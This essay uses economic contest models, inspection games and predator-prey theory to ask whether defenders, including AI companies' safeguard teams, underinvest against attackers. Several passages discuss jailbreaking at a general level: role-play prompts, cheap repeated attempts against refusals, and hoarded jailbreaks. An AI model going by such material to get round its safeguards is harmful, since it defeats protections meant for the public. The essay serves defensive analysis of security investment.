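# Asymmetric stakes between attackers and defenders, and their effect on AI safety effort

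## What is claimed, and what counts as a stake

The argument from asymmetric stakes is an explanation of why defences fail. It starts from a comparison between a burglar and a night guard. A burglar who fails may go to prison, while a guard who fails to stop a burglary may get a reprimand and go home as usual. If people try harder when more hangs on the result, the burglar will plan more carefully than the guard patrols, and the warehouse will lose more than it should. The same may be true at AI companies, where staff try to prevent users from getting dangerous help out of AI models. Written out, the argument runs:

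1. Failure costs the attacker more, personally, than it costs the defender.
2. People work harder when they have more to lose.
3. So defenders do less than the harm from a successful attack warrants.
4. The same holds for the teams that protect AI models.

The first two lines support the third less than they seem to. If they are true, defenders try less hard than attackers, but defenders may still do as much as the harm warrants. For example, a guard with a good lock may do enough with hardly any effort.

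### The AI version

Safeguards are measures that stop an AI model from helping with harmful requests. Companies train their models to refuse, run separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes these measures. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds human review after the fact, rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and staff who fix new weaknesses as they appear. The safeguard team builds and runs these measures. A jailbreak gets the model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a harmful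 domain.

Effort seems to make safeguards stronger. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two years of attacks on leading models by a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team had broken every model it tested, but one took about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies attributes the increase mainly to targeted investment by companies, and much less to the models becoming more capable. If safeguards get stronger when companies work on them, too little work would leave them weaker than they could be.

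It is unclear whether the first premise, that the attacker loses more by failing, holds for AI. A burglar who trips an alarm risks arrest, while someone whose prompt the model refuses may lose a few seconds and try another wording. ARI remarks in passing that layered safeguards make an attack harder and more expensive but do not raise the risk of punishment. If that is right, AI reverses the burglary case, because an engineer with a job and a reputation has more to lose than an anonymous user and, by the second premise, should try harder. Any argument that AI companies defend too little would then need another basis, most obviously harm that falls outside the company.

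### Whose stake

A party's stake is the difference between its outcome if it wins and its outcome if it loses. Suppose a burglar expects to make $5,000 from a job and would pay $50,000 to stay out of prison. The burglar's stake is $55,000, most of which comes from the penalty for failure. A jailbreaker who risks no penalty can still have a large stake if the prize is large. Unlike the guard on duty, the burglar can also choose to stay home, so harsh sentences may deter some burglars as well as make others more careful.

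The social loss is the whole harm of a successful attack, whoever bears it. On the defending side, the personal stake is the part of that harm that falls on the individual guard or engineer, and the organisational stake is the part that falls on the employer.

These can differ even in sign. In 2007 the grocery chain Whole Foods fired an employee in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for catching a shoplifter who was running away with a backpack of stolen food. Company rules forbade staff to touch customers. Schneier (2009), in *How Perverse Incentives Drive Bad Security Decisions*, gives the value of the food as $346 and argues that the rule made sense for the company, because a lawsuit from one innocent shopper tackled by mistake would cost far more. The employee lost a job by stopping the thief and would have lost nothing by letting him go, so the employee's stake in a successful defence was negative.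 The company stood to save $346, but the risk of lawsuits outweighed that. Society had more than $346 at stake, since thieves who get away may steal again elsewhere. Schneier adds that the policy works only while the police and other factors keep the number of shoplifters down.

Personal blame can also make defenders too cautious. Schneier's example is the American prison camp at Guantanamo, which kept holding people who were probably innocent because no officer wanted to be the one who released the next Osama bin Laden. An officer risked ruin by signing a release that proved to be a mistake, but risked very little by not signing. This fits the second premise fairly well but contradicts the first, at least as a general rule about guards.

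Underinvestment means spending less on defence than the amount that minimises expected social loss plus the cost of defence, and overinvestment means spending more. This benchmark is the *x* that minimises *L(x) + x*, where *L(x)* is the expected social loss when *x* is spent on defence. The invented figures below are for a warehouse where each nightly patrol costs $20,000 a year. In the last column, an insurer pays 80% of any loss and charges the same premium however many patrols there are.

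| Patrols | Expected loss | Cost of patrols | Total for society | Total for the insured owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $35,000 | $40,000 | $75,000 | $47,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $66,000 |

One patrol is best for society, even though burglars still take $50,000 a year. The insured owner does best with none. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The calculation that shows the owner underinvests does not include the burglar's prison term.

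A break-in is therefore weak evidence of underinvestment, and so is a burglar who works harder than the guard. Showing underinvestment requires estimating how bad the harm is and how much of it another dollar of defence would prevent. Both estimates are feasible for a warehouse, but they are close to guesses for a jailbreak that might help someone make a biological weapon.

### Other advantages of the attacker

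Three other imbalances often get mixed up with unequal stakes. The best known is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. In October 1984 an IRA bomb in a Brighton hotel killed five people and narrowly missed the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The IRA told her afterwards, in a statement reprinted by the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always." Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma, and *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015) is a study for the think tank RAND of how organisations protect their networks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* applies the idea to AI. It describes the attacker's task as a search problem, finding one path that works, and the defender's as a coverage problem, blocking or at least ranking every path.

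If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, regardless of what either side stands to lose.

A good reply, from Bejtlich's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), is that an intruder inside a network has to avoid every chance of detection, while the defender needs to notice only one sign to begin a response. Others call this the attacker's dilemma. By the same arithmetic, an intruder who takes twenty steps, each with a 5% chance of being noticed, has a 64% chance of discovery. Bejtlich adds that a bigger intrusion leaves more signs. The IRA may have needed luck only once, but the Brighton bomber had to avoid detection for as long as the police kept looking. He had hidden the device 24 days before it went off, and the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one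 last document* credits careful police work with his arrest and imprisonment.

How much this helps depends on whether defenders can see the signs, and how soon. Bejtlich concedes that security teams often can't see them, because other departments own the computers. If an AI company spots a jailbreak a day later, it can close the account, but the user still has the answer.

An attacker's need for only one success can itself create unequal personal stakes. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes how this happens in academic work. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and adapting attackers, and to keep the model useful. Researchers who build defences are therefore the ones penalised for incomplete results, the reverse of the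 burglar and guard example.

Attempts may also be cheap, which changes the best defence even when nobody's stake changes. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a game in which the attacker responds to a plan the defender has committed to. The defender can pay to find weaknesses sooner, to repair a compromise faster, or both. One experiment varies only the attacker's cost. At the lowest cost, 0.125 in the model's units, the best plan puts all the extra money into faster repair. Compared with a defender who can pay only for discovery, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Once the attacker's cost reaches 0.6, both the defender with the full choice and the one limited to discovery can deter the attack altogether. So a defender who lets cheap attacks through and repairs the damage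 quickly may be acting sensibly, even though this could look like a lack of effort from outside.

The last imbalance is in knowledge. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a strong jailbreak is a valuable asset, and that attackers may save their best ones until more capable models come out. If so, a team that judges its safeguards by the attacks it sees will overestimate them. Defenders also have secrets, such as what their monitors look for. Doubling engineers' bonuses at an AI company would change their personal stakes, but the company would still face attempts that take few resources, hidden jailbreaks, and an opponent who needs to succeed only once.

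### Where the argument comes from

Biologists made a version of this argument in the 1970s, but with the defender having more to lose. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle. The prey runs for its life and the predator only for its dinner, so natural selection should act more strongly on the prey and keep it ahead.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the principle into equations and found that other factors easily override it. Their first model treats fitness as expected lifespan and asks which side gains proportionally more from slightly better odds in an encounter. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

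*b* < (*ap*)² × (*N*ᵧ / *N*ₓ) × (*μ*ᵧ / *μ*ₓ)

where *b* measures how badly failed hunts shorten a predator's life, *a* is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, and *p* is the share that succeed. *N*ᵧ and *N*ₓ are the numbers of predators and prey, and *μ*ᵧ and *μ*ₓ their death rates from other causes. Take one attack per unit of time, a success rate of one half and equal background death rates. With equal numbers of predators and prey, the principle holds for any *b* below 0.25. With ten prey to each predator, the limit drops to 0.025. An animal that rarely meets its enemy gains little from being fast, however bad the meeting would be. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle.

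The analogy with guards is loose, because selection over generations is different from effort. But it suggests a correction to the second premise, that people work harder when they have more to lose. How often they face the loss should matter too. A burglar faces security on every job, while a guard encounters no burglar on most nights. A safeguard team at a large AI company presumably differs from the guard, since it faces attempts all the time.

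Andrew Mack's 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* used unequal stakes to explain defeats such as those in Vietnam and Algeria. Here too, the side that came from outside has less to lose. A great power fighting abroad has "no direct survival interest at stake", so the war has to compete with its other political and economic aims.

The burglar story reverses this pattern because the guard is an employee defending someone else's warehouse, while prey defend their own lives. The closest published source for this part of the argument comes from economics. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), write that systems are especially prone to failure when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers. They also stress externalities, which are effects on others that a party neither pays nor gets paid for. In one of their examples, from the economist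 Hal Varian, a computer owner would spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own disk but might not spend it to stop his machine from attacking someone else's. Ross Anderson's chapter *Economics*, in his textbook *Security Engineering*, makes the same point about guards and notes that when people cannot capture the full benefit of their work, society gets less of it than would be ideal.

This supports the third premise, that defenders do less than the harm warrants, without relying on the first. Anderson and Moore compare what the guard loses with what the victim loses. Their reasoning does not depend on how much the attacker stands to lose, so it would apply equally to a burglar who faced no penalty.

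Writers on AI have made parts of the argument. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare training models against jailbreaks to the cat-and-mouse game of cybersecurity, but the comparison is more about moves and countermoves than about what either side has to lose. Personal stakes do come up in *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, an online debate over whether the people who assess an AI company's risks should own its shares. No known source makes the full argument, from the burglar's prison sentence to the effort of a safeguard team.

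## Contest models: how effort depends on what each side can lose

Contest models are economists' standard way of working out how hard two opponents will try when one wants to take something and the other wants to keep it. They support the premise that people work harder when they have more to lose, but give less support to the rest of the argument. In these models, defenders can spend far too little even when attackers face no penalty, and a penalty for failed attacks can strengthen or weaken the defence, depending mostly on who moves first.

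### The simplest contest

Suppose an attacker spends effort *a* and a defender spends effort *d*, both measured in money, and the attack succeeds with probability

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

Suppose an attacker's chance of success equals its share of the two sides' total spending. An attacker who spends as much as the defender then succeeds half the time, and one who spends twice as much succeeds two times in three. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study spending to win favours from government. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of related games, describes the rule as well suited to cybersecurity investment, where more spending always helps but each extra dollar helps less than the last.

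The attacker gains *G* if he succeeds and suffers *F* if he fails. The defender personally loses *L* if the attack succeeds. Their expected payoffs are:

- attacker: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *a*, which equals *p*(*G* + *F*) − *F* − *a*
- defender: −*pL* − *d*

The attacker's stake, *G* + *F*, multiplies the probability of success, so it determines how hard he tries. The separate −*F* term doesn't change with his effort, so it affects only whether he attacks.

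Each side keeps spending until one more dollar brings back only a dollar. An extra dollar of attack raises *p* by *d*/(*a* + *d*)², and an extra dollar of defence lowers it by *a*/(*a* + *d*)². At the point where neither side wants to change,

(*G* + *F*) × *d*/(*a* + *d*)² = 1 and *L* × *a*/(*a* + *d*)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives

*a* / *d* = (*G* + *F*) / *L*

The ratio of efforts equals the ratio of stakes, so the attack succeeds with probability (*G* + *F*)/(*G* + *F* + *L*). If *S* = *G* + *F* is the attacker's stake, he spends *S*²*L*/(*S* + *L*)², the defender spends *SL*²/(*S* + *L*)², and the attacker's expected profit is *S*³/(*S* + *L*)² − *F*. He attacks only if that profit is positive.

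Here are some cases in which the attacker gains 100 from success:

| Penalty *F* | Defender's loss *L* | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Attack succeeds | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 67% | 44.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 80% | 28.0 |
| 0 | 100 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67% | −11.1 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 8.3 | 82.6 | 9% | 0.8 |

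### What a penalty does

Suppose a guard would lose 50 from a successful attack, while the attacker would gain 100 and faces no penalty for failing. The attacker puts in twice as much effort as the guard and wins two times in three. Adding a penalty of 100 for failure doubles the attacker's stake, so he tries harder, while the guard cuts his effort from 11.1 to 8. The attack then succeeds 80% of the time, and the attacker still expects to come out ahead. The guard is worse off, since his effort plus his expected loss rises from 44.4 to 48.

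The guard has not become careless. Against a more determined attacker, each dollar of guarding prevents less loss, so he buys less of it.

If the guard has 100 at stake, the same penalty deters the attacker, who would lose 11.1 on average by attacking. The penalty is enough to deter him when the guard's stake is above about 83. This assumes that the guard can tell when an attacker has arrived and respond. If the guard can't, and expects nobody to come, he will stop guarding, which makes attacking attractive again. Inspection games deal with this problem.

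So a penalty for failure deters some attackers and makes those who remain try harder. In the example with *L* = 50, the success rate rises from two in three to four in five, so the penalty reduces the number of successful attacks only if it deters more than one attacker in six.

*Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) shows more generally that raising the stake of the favourite, the side that values winning more, makes the favourite try harder and the underdog try less. Raising the underdog's stake makes both try harder. A penalty therefore reduces the effort of guards who have less at stake than the attacker, but it can increase the effort of guards who have more. For example, with *L* = 150, a penalty of 10 raises the guard's effort slightly, from 36 to 36.6, and the attacker's from 24 to 26.8.

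The last row of the table is the most relevant to underinvestment. Suppose society loses 1,000 from a successful attack but the guard bears only 50 of that loss, and the attacker faces no penalty. The guard spends 11.1, and the expected social loss plus his spending comes to 678. A defender who bore the whole 1,000 would spend 82.6 and lose only 9% of the time, for a total of 174. A penalty of 100 for failure would raise the first total to 808 if the attacker still attacked. The guard's small stake therefore adds about four times as much to the total as the penalty does.

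A well-motivated defender also makes small penalties effective. Against a defender with 1,000 at stake, the attacker expects to earn only 0.8, so a penalty of 1 is enough to deter him. Without a penalty, he always attacks in this model, because a small enough effort always has a positive expected return.

The argument so far applies to a penalty for failing. If the police are just as likely to catch a burglar who gets away with the goods as one who trips the alarm, then succeeding doesn't reduce his risk of prison, and his stake goes back to 100. He may decide to stay home, but if he breaks in, he will try no harder than a burglar who has no fear of prison. Punishing successful attacks after the fact therefore deters people without making those who still attack try harder.

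Observers can also easily mistake a low cost of effort for a large stake. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) separates a contestant's "motivation", which is how much he values the prize, from his "strength", which is how much he gets from each unit of effort. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden 2026) solves the contest for any number of players with different costs, and the solution depends on each player's stake divided by his cost per unit of effort. In the example with *L* = 50 and no penalty, halving the attacker's costs produces the same efforts and the same 80% success rate as a penalty of 100, but his expected profit is 64 with the halved costs and 28 with the penalty. Someone who saw only the two sides' efforts could not tell whether the attacker feared a penalty or had better tools.

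### When failure is nearly free

The contest gives the attacker one attempt. An attacker who loses almost nothing by failing will try again, and if each try succeeds independently with probability *q*, his chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

When *q* = 1%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 63% after a hundred tries, as mentioned earlier, and 95% after three hundred. If the defender cuts *q* to 0.1%, the chance after three hundred tries falls to 26%.

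Suppose an attacker can keep trying, success is worth 100 to him, and each try has a 1% chance of succeeding. He will keep trying as long as each try costs him less than 1, including any expected penalty. Because he faces the same choice after every failure, he either never starts or continues until he succeeds, which takes a hundred tries on average. A penalty of slightly more than 1 per failed try would stop him. That is much less severe than prison, but it has to apply to nearly every failure.

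The formula overstates the attacker's chances if his tries are near copies. A filter that reliably recognises a dangerous topic may block three hundred wordings as easily as one. But if the attacker learns from each refusal, *q* rises with each try and the formula understates his chances.

Defenders can also repeat their efforts. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* considers a team that tests a system in rounds and has at least a fixed chance of finding each remaining weakness in each round. With a thousand weaknesses and a 1% chance of finding each, about 990 rounds are enough for a 95% chance of fixing them all. An attacker with the same odds per try needs about 300, because one success is enough. The defender needs fewer rounds if one repair blocks a whole family of attacks. The result also assumes that repairs last, which is a strong assumption for AI models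 because further training can undo earlier protection. If new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, for example because the model accepts longer conversations, the team may eventually fix each weakness but always have at least one still open.

### Predators and prey

A fox that misses a rabbit can try again. Under Dawkins and Krebs's life-dinner principle, the "penalty of failure" is greater for the prey, so the prey, as the defender, should be ahead. The contest formula also favors the rabbit, which would escape 95% of the time if it had 100 at stake and the fox had 5. Dawkins and Krebs accepted that a fox that keeps failing will starve, but they thought it might breed first.

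McLean and colleagues summarise other biologists' reasons for doubt. Greenwood noted in 1984 that some defences, such as gathering in groups, can make hunting easier. Abrams pointed out in 1986 that prey with better defences may become more numerous, so that more frequent encounters make up for predators' lower success per attack. Brodie and Brodie argued in 1999 that strong selection on prey can use up the inherited variation that further evolution depends on. They also doubted that predators would evolve in response to prey at all unless the prey were dangerous.

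A more direct challenge is that prey may often escape for a different reason. *The dicey dinner dilemma* (Humphreys and Ruxton, 2020) models a long chase in which the prey can do something dangerous for both animals, such as running down a steep slope. The predator must then follow or give up, and since it would be risking its life for a meal, it often does best to give up. This explanation also depends on unequal stakes, but they affect the decision to continue the attack, much as the −*F* in the contest does, and the two species need not evolve at different rates. McLean and colleagues add that each predator takes part in many more chases than each prey animal does, so its risks accumulate faster and it has more reason to break off.

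Their own model of lifespan shows that the stakes in one encounter are a poor guide to how strongly selection acts on each side. Suppose that prey die only from being eaten and predators only from starvation. Halving the success rate of attacks then doubles the prey's expected lifespan, and doubling the success rate doubles the predator's. Selection on the two is equal, even though the prey risks its life in each chase and the predator risks only a meal. Selection is stronger on the prey, as the life-dinner principle claims, only if there are other causes of death and the ratio of predators to prey is right.

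In another model, McLean and colleagues let running speeds evolve on both sides, with the faster animal winning each encounter. The gap in speed often settles at a steady level. Where prey greatly outnumber predators, the predators end up faster and may succeed in almost every attack. The model does not produce the opposite extreme, in which attacks nearly always fail, because hungry predators then face strong selection for speed. When either side is much faster, selection weakens on both, since a slightly faster rabbit still can't outrun a much faster fox.

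Lopsided economic contests have the same feature. If the guard in the first example has 5 at stake instead of 50, he puts in just 0.2 units of effort. The attacker cuts his effort from 22.2 to 4.5 and still succeeds 95% of the time. Low effort by attackers may therefore be a sign of weak defences.

### Defenders who move first

In the models so far, neither side can commit in advance. But a defender can lock a gate or publish a security standard, which the attacker can see before deciding what to do. Economists call this a Stackelberg model, in which a leader chooses first and a follower sees the choice and responds.

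In the simplest contest, an attacker who sees a defence of *d* earns an expected profit of (√*S* − √*d*)² − *F*. With no penalty, a defender has to spend 100, the full value of the prize, to deter him. With a penalty of 100, slightly more than 17 is enough. The guard with 50 at stake would be better off spending that, since without commitment he loses 48 in effort and expected damage. If he can commit, the penalty therefore reduces the attacker's success rate to zero, whereas it raised the rate from 67% to 80% when he could not.

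Without a penalty, moving first helps the same guard very little. His best plan is to spend 6.25 and lose three times in four, which lowers his total cost from 44.4 to 43.8. In *A Tullock-contest-based approach for cyber security investments* (2023), Iliaev, Oren and Segev prove an upper limit on how much a defender can save by moving first when both sides divide their resources among several information assets.

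Older work on security spending often treated the threat as fixed, according to Hausken (2006), and so left out the attacker's response. In the best-known model of this kind (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss from a breach. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who chooses how many tries to make, using the retry formula above. It adapts a RAND Corporation model of weapons deployment from around 1951. In the adapted model, the defender may find it worth spending up to the entire loss.

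In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach gains the attacker 10 and costs the defender 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and attempts on an undefended system succeed 75% of the time. The attacker then makes about 1.9 attempts (the model allows fractions). If the defender lowers the chance of success per attempt to 24%, the attacker makes 3.7 attempts, because he needs more of them to succeed. He gives up only when the chance falls below 9.5%. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching that point the price of deterrence. Here it is 6.9, which is less than the defender's overall cost under any partial defense.

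The defender's best choice can also be to spend nothing. In a larger example, the breach is worth $100,000 to each side and each attempt costs $10,000. If 80% of attempts succeed against the undefended system, deterrence costs about $95,000, while the expected loss from doing nothing is about $94,000. Partial defence isn't worth its cost either, because it moves the system into the range where attackers make the most attempts. In this model, a firm may therefore have no security because it started from a very weak position, and not necessarily because it is negligent.

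*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* uses nearly the same rule as the simplest contest. The attacker finds a given weakness before the defender does with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), where *r* is how productive his effort is and *m* is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses. Attack stops when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *vr* / *c*

where *μ* is the speed of repair after a compromise, *v* the attacker's benefit per unit of time, and *c* his cost per unit of effort. Either faster discovery or faster repair can get the defender there.

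In the model, defenders with more to lose invest more in discovery. For example, let repair speed, the starting rate of discovery, *r* and *c* all be 1, with *v* at 4 and each extra unit of discovery costing 1.5. A defender who loses 4 per unit of time while compromised buys no extra discovery, and half the attacks succeed. One who loses 8 buys some, and a third succeed. One who loses 16 buys enough to deter attacks fully. Each choice is rational for the defender, but if the company loses 4 and society loses 16, the company will add nothing to its existing defences even though deterrence would be best for everyone else. These numbers illustrate the model and do not come from data about real attacks.

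Here too, the attacker may respond to better defence by trying harder. If his effort costs 0.25 per unit instead of 1, raising the rate of discovery from 1 to 4 increases his effort from 3 to 4 but lowers his chance of success from 75% to 50%. An AI company that sees more determined attacks after improving its safeguards should not conclude that the improvement failed.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, suggests another reason for such a response. In this model, the attacker's spending on AI makes attacks more powerful and also makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect is worth more when there is more defence to weaken, so the defender's spending can increase the attacker's return on spending. Past a certain point, however, the defence becomes strong enough to discourage the attacker.

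Bono also considers defenders who must protect many entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Suppose a company has a fixed capacity to process warnings and must divide it among ten entry points. If it can't use warnings from one to protect another, an extra unit of attack becomes ten times as effective, relative to an extra unit of defence, as it would be with a single entry point. The factor falls to about 1.8 if warnings carry over at half strength, and the disadvantage disappears if the company can use every warning everywhere. Using information better can therefore help a defender more than a bigger budget.

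Bono argues that companies as a group may spend too much on private protection rather than too little, because a company that improves its own defences may send attackers to its neighbours. But they share too little information about attacks, because each company gets only part of the benefit from sharing. Bono infers this from other results about public goods, not from a model with several defenders. The argument seems plausible for thieves who can choose among similar banks. It seems less plausible for someone who wants a particular answer and will take it from whichever AI model provides it, since protecting one model then achieves little.

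### Winners, prizes and employees

The results also depend on the smooth contest rule. If whoever makes more effort wins for certain, each side has to be unpredictable, since an opponent who knew its effort could slightly exceed it. With the attacker's stake at 100 and the guard's at 50, average efforts are 25 and 12.5, still in proportion to the stakes, and the attacker wins 75% of the time. Adding a penalty of 100 if the attacker loses still discourages the guard, whose effort halves, and the attacker then wins 87.5% of the time. But the penalty no longer makes the attacker try harder. His average effort stays at 25 because he never needs to exceed the guard's stake of 50.

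Fighting may also damage the prize. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) includes a winner-takes-all example in which an army invades territory that the war ruins. If the invader destroys at least as much value as the destruction costs him, the defender is more than twice as likely to win, even when effort costs both sides the same. A participation cost for the aggressor also deters invasion effectively in this setting. Damage to the prize protects less against burglars and jailbreakers, since stolen goods and dangerous instructions usually survive the attack.

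All of these models treat the defender as one person with one stake, whereas a company relies on its staff. Díaz-García and colleagues examine a coordinator who can't tell subordinates how hard to work but can decide how much each gains from winning. The coordinator shares out the whole prize among them. In one example, an outside opponent faces two subordinates, one of whom finds effort more than three times as burdensome as the other. If both value the prize at its true worth of 1, the opponent wins 18% of the time. The best arrangement sets the values at 1.44 for the subordinate who finds effort more burdensome and 0.79 for the other, and the opponent then wins 9% of the time. When both find effort equally burdensome, the coordinator gains nothing by changing the values. The coordinator cares only about winning, so the calculation leaves out the burden of the extra effort on the staff.

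## Models of guards, criminals and firms: when defence is too weak or too strong

Most guards don't know on a given night whether there is anyone to catch. In an inspection game, one party chooses whether to offend, another chooses whether to spend resources on checking, and neither knows the other's choice.

### The inspection game

Suppose a warehouse worker can steal something at the end of a shift, and a guard at the gate can check his bag. Theft gains the worker *g*, but he pays a penalty *P* if the guard checks. A check costs the guard *k* in time and trouble, and catching a thief is worth *r* to him. The penalty is larger than the gain from theft, and the reward is larger than the cost of checking. With the payoffs that Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, use for this game, the possible outcomes are:

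| | Guard checks | Guard does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Worker steals | worker *g* − *P*, guard *r* − *k* | worker *g*, guard 0 |
| Worker does not steal | worker 0, guard −*k* | worker 0, guard 0 |

If the guard always checked, the worker would never steal, and checking would be a waste of time. But if the guard then stopped checking, the worker would always steal, and checking would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, like a penalty taker and a goalkeeper.

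Let *c* be the probability of a check and *s* the probability of theft. Stealing gains the worker *g* − *cP* on average. He would always steal if this were positive and never steal if it were negative, so it has to be zero. Checking gains the guard *sr* − *k*, which has to be zero for the same reason. Therefore

*c* = *g* / *P* and *s* = *k* / *r*

If a worker gains $100 by stealing and faces a $500 penalty if caught, and a guard pays $20 to check and earns $100 for catching a thief, the guard checks 20% of the time and the worker steals 20% of the time. Doubling the penalty to $1,000 halves the checks to 10% but leaves theft at 20%. A smaller risk of being caught now deters the worker, so the guard checks less often, until the worker is as tempted as before. The share of thieves who get away rises from 80% to 90%.

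This resembles the story of the burglar and the guard, because in both the guard is less active when the offender faces a harsh penalty. But the amount of theft depends on the guard's own stake. If catching a thief were worth only $25 to the guard, the worker would steal 80% of the time, whatever the penalty.

The game also casts doubt on the premise that people work harder when they have more to lose. Doubling the guard's reward to $200 halves theft, but he still checks 20% of the time. The worker steals less because he expects a keener guard, and with fewer thefts to find, the guard has no reason to check more often than before. Someone comparing well-paid and badly paid guards could therefore find no difference in effort, even though the higher pay had halved theft.

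Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties reduce law enforcement but not crime. He argued that to reduce crime, governments have to change what the police gain and lose.

### Objections, and inspectors who commit first

*Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) shows that this result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the warehouse owner announces that a machine will select slightly more than 20% of bags at random, and the guard has to check those. Stealing no longer pays, so theft stops, at a cost of about $4 per worker per shift. A higher penalty would then let the owner save money by making fewer checks without any return of theft, so less checking would not be a sign of neglect.

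Hirshleifer and Rasmusen find that, even when both sides choose at the same time, the result holds only if their choices are limited and the changes in payoffs are small. If the penalty in the example fell below $100, the worker would steal every time.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's main criticism of policy analysis had survived the many commentaries on it. He had argued that policy analysis treated the police as a fixed risk instead of as people who respond. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, then obtained the same result as before in two more models, one in which neither side is sure of the other's payoffs and one in which both have more than two options. However, Rauhut and Junker found in the laboratory that higher penalties reduced both inspection and theft.

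Commitment can also deter violations over a series of inspections. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to use over time. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

But commitment helps only if the inspector wants offences to stop. If inspectors commit first, rewarding them for catching offenders can increase crime. To see how, let the guard choose the rate of checks himself, and suppose each theft costs him $15 in trouble with his employer. He has two sensible options:

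- Check slightly more than 20% of bags. Nobody steals, and he loses $4 per worker in checking costs.
- Check slightly less than 20%. Everybody steals, and he earns about $16 per worker from catching thieves (20% of $100 minus $20). After the $15 for trouble with his employer, he is $1 ahead.

He prefers the theft. If the reward were $50 instead of $100, letting people steal would cost him $9 per worker, so he would rather stop them. He changes his mind at a reward of $75, or in general *hP*/*g*, where *h* is what each theft costs him. A harsher penalty makes the problem less likely. With a $1,000 penalty, he could catch only 10% of thieves without deterring them, so he would prefer the theft only if the reward exceeded $150.

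*Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) reviews this literature and adds a case in which a single inspector faces many would-be criminals over a long period, and the criminals are not fully rational.

### Penalties and private vigilance

Householders are protecting their own property, so they don't have the guard's problem of a small personal stake. But a harsher penalty for burglars can still make householders less careful. *A Theory of Crime and Vigilance* (Vásquez, 2022) models potential victims who choose how vigilant to be, and finds that a higher penalty can raise the number of crimes.

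An invented town shows how. Burglars choose houses at random and can't see in advance which are well protected. The number of attempts per year is

attempts = 400 × (chance of success) − penalty

with the penalty in arbitrary units. Vigilance that makes a fraction *f* of attempts fail costs the householders 50*f*² altogether, measured in average burglary losses. Each householder takes the number of attempts as given and weighs the cost of more vigilance against the loss it prevents. With *A* attempts, the result is a failure rate of *A*%.

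| Penalty | Attempts | Failure rate | Successful burglaries | Cost of vigilance | Householders' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80% | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 150 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 300 | 20 | 20% | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 350 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

A penalty of 150 prevents 30 attempts a year, but householders relax so much that successful burglaries rise from 16 to 25. Once attempts are rare, householders have little vigilance left to give up, and raising the penalty further reduces burglary. Vásquez calls this a criminal Laffer curve, after the idea that raising tax rates can first increase and then decrease tax revenue. He finds that penalties raise crime when victims spend more on vigilance than they expect to lose, as in the town without a penalty, where they spend 32 and lose 16.

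The householders are better off at every step, even the one where burglaries increase. Successful crime can therefore rise when householders need less defence and sensibly reduce it.

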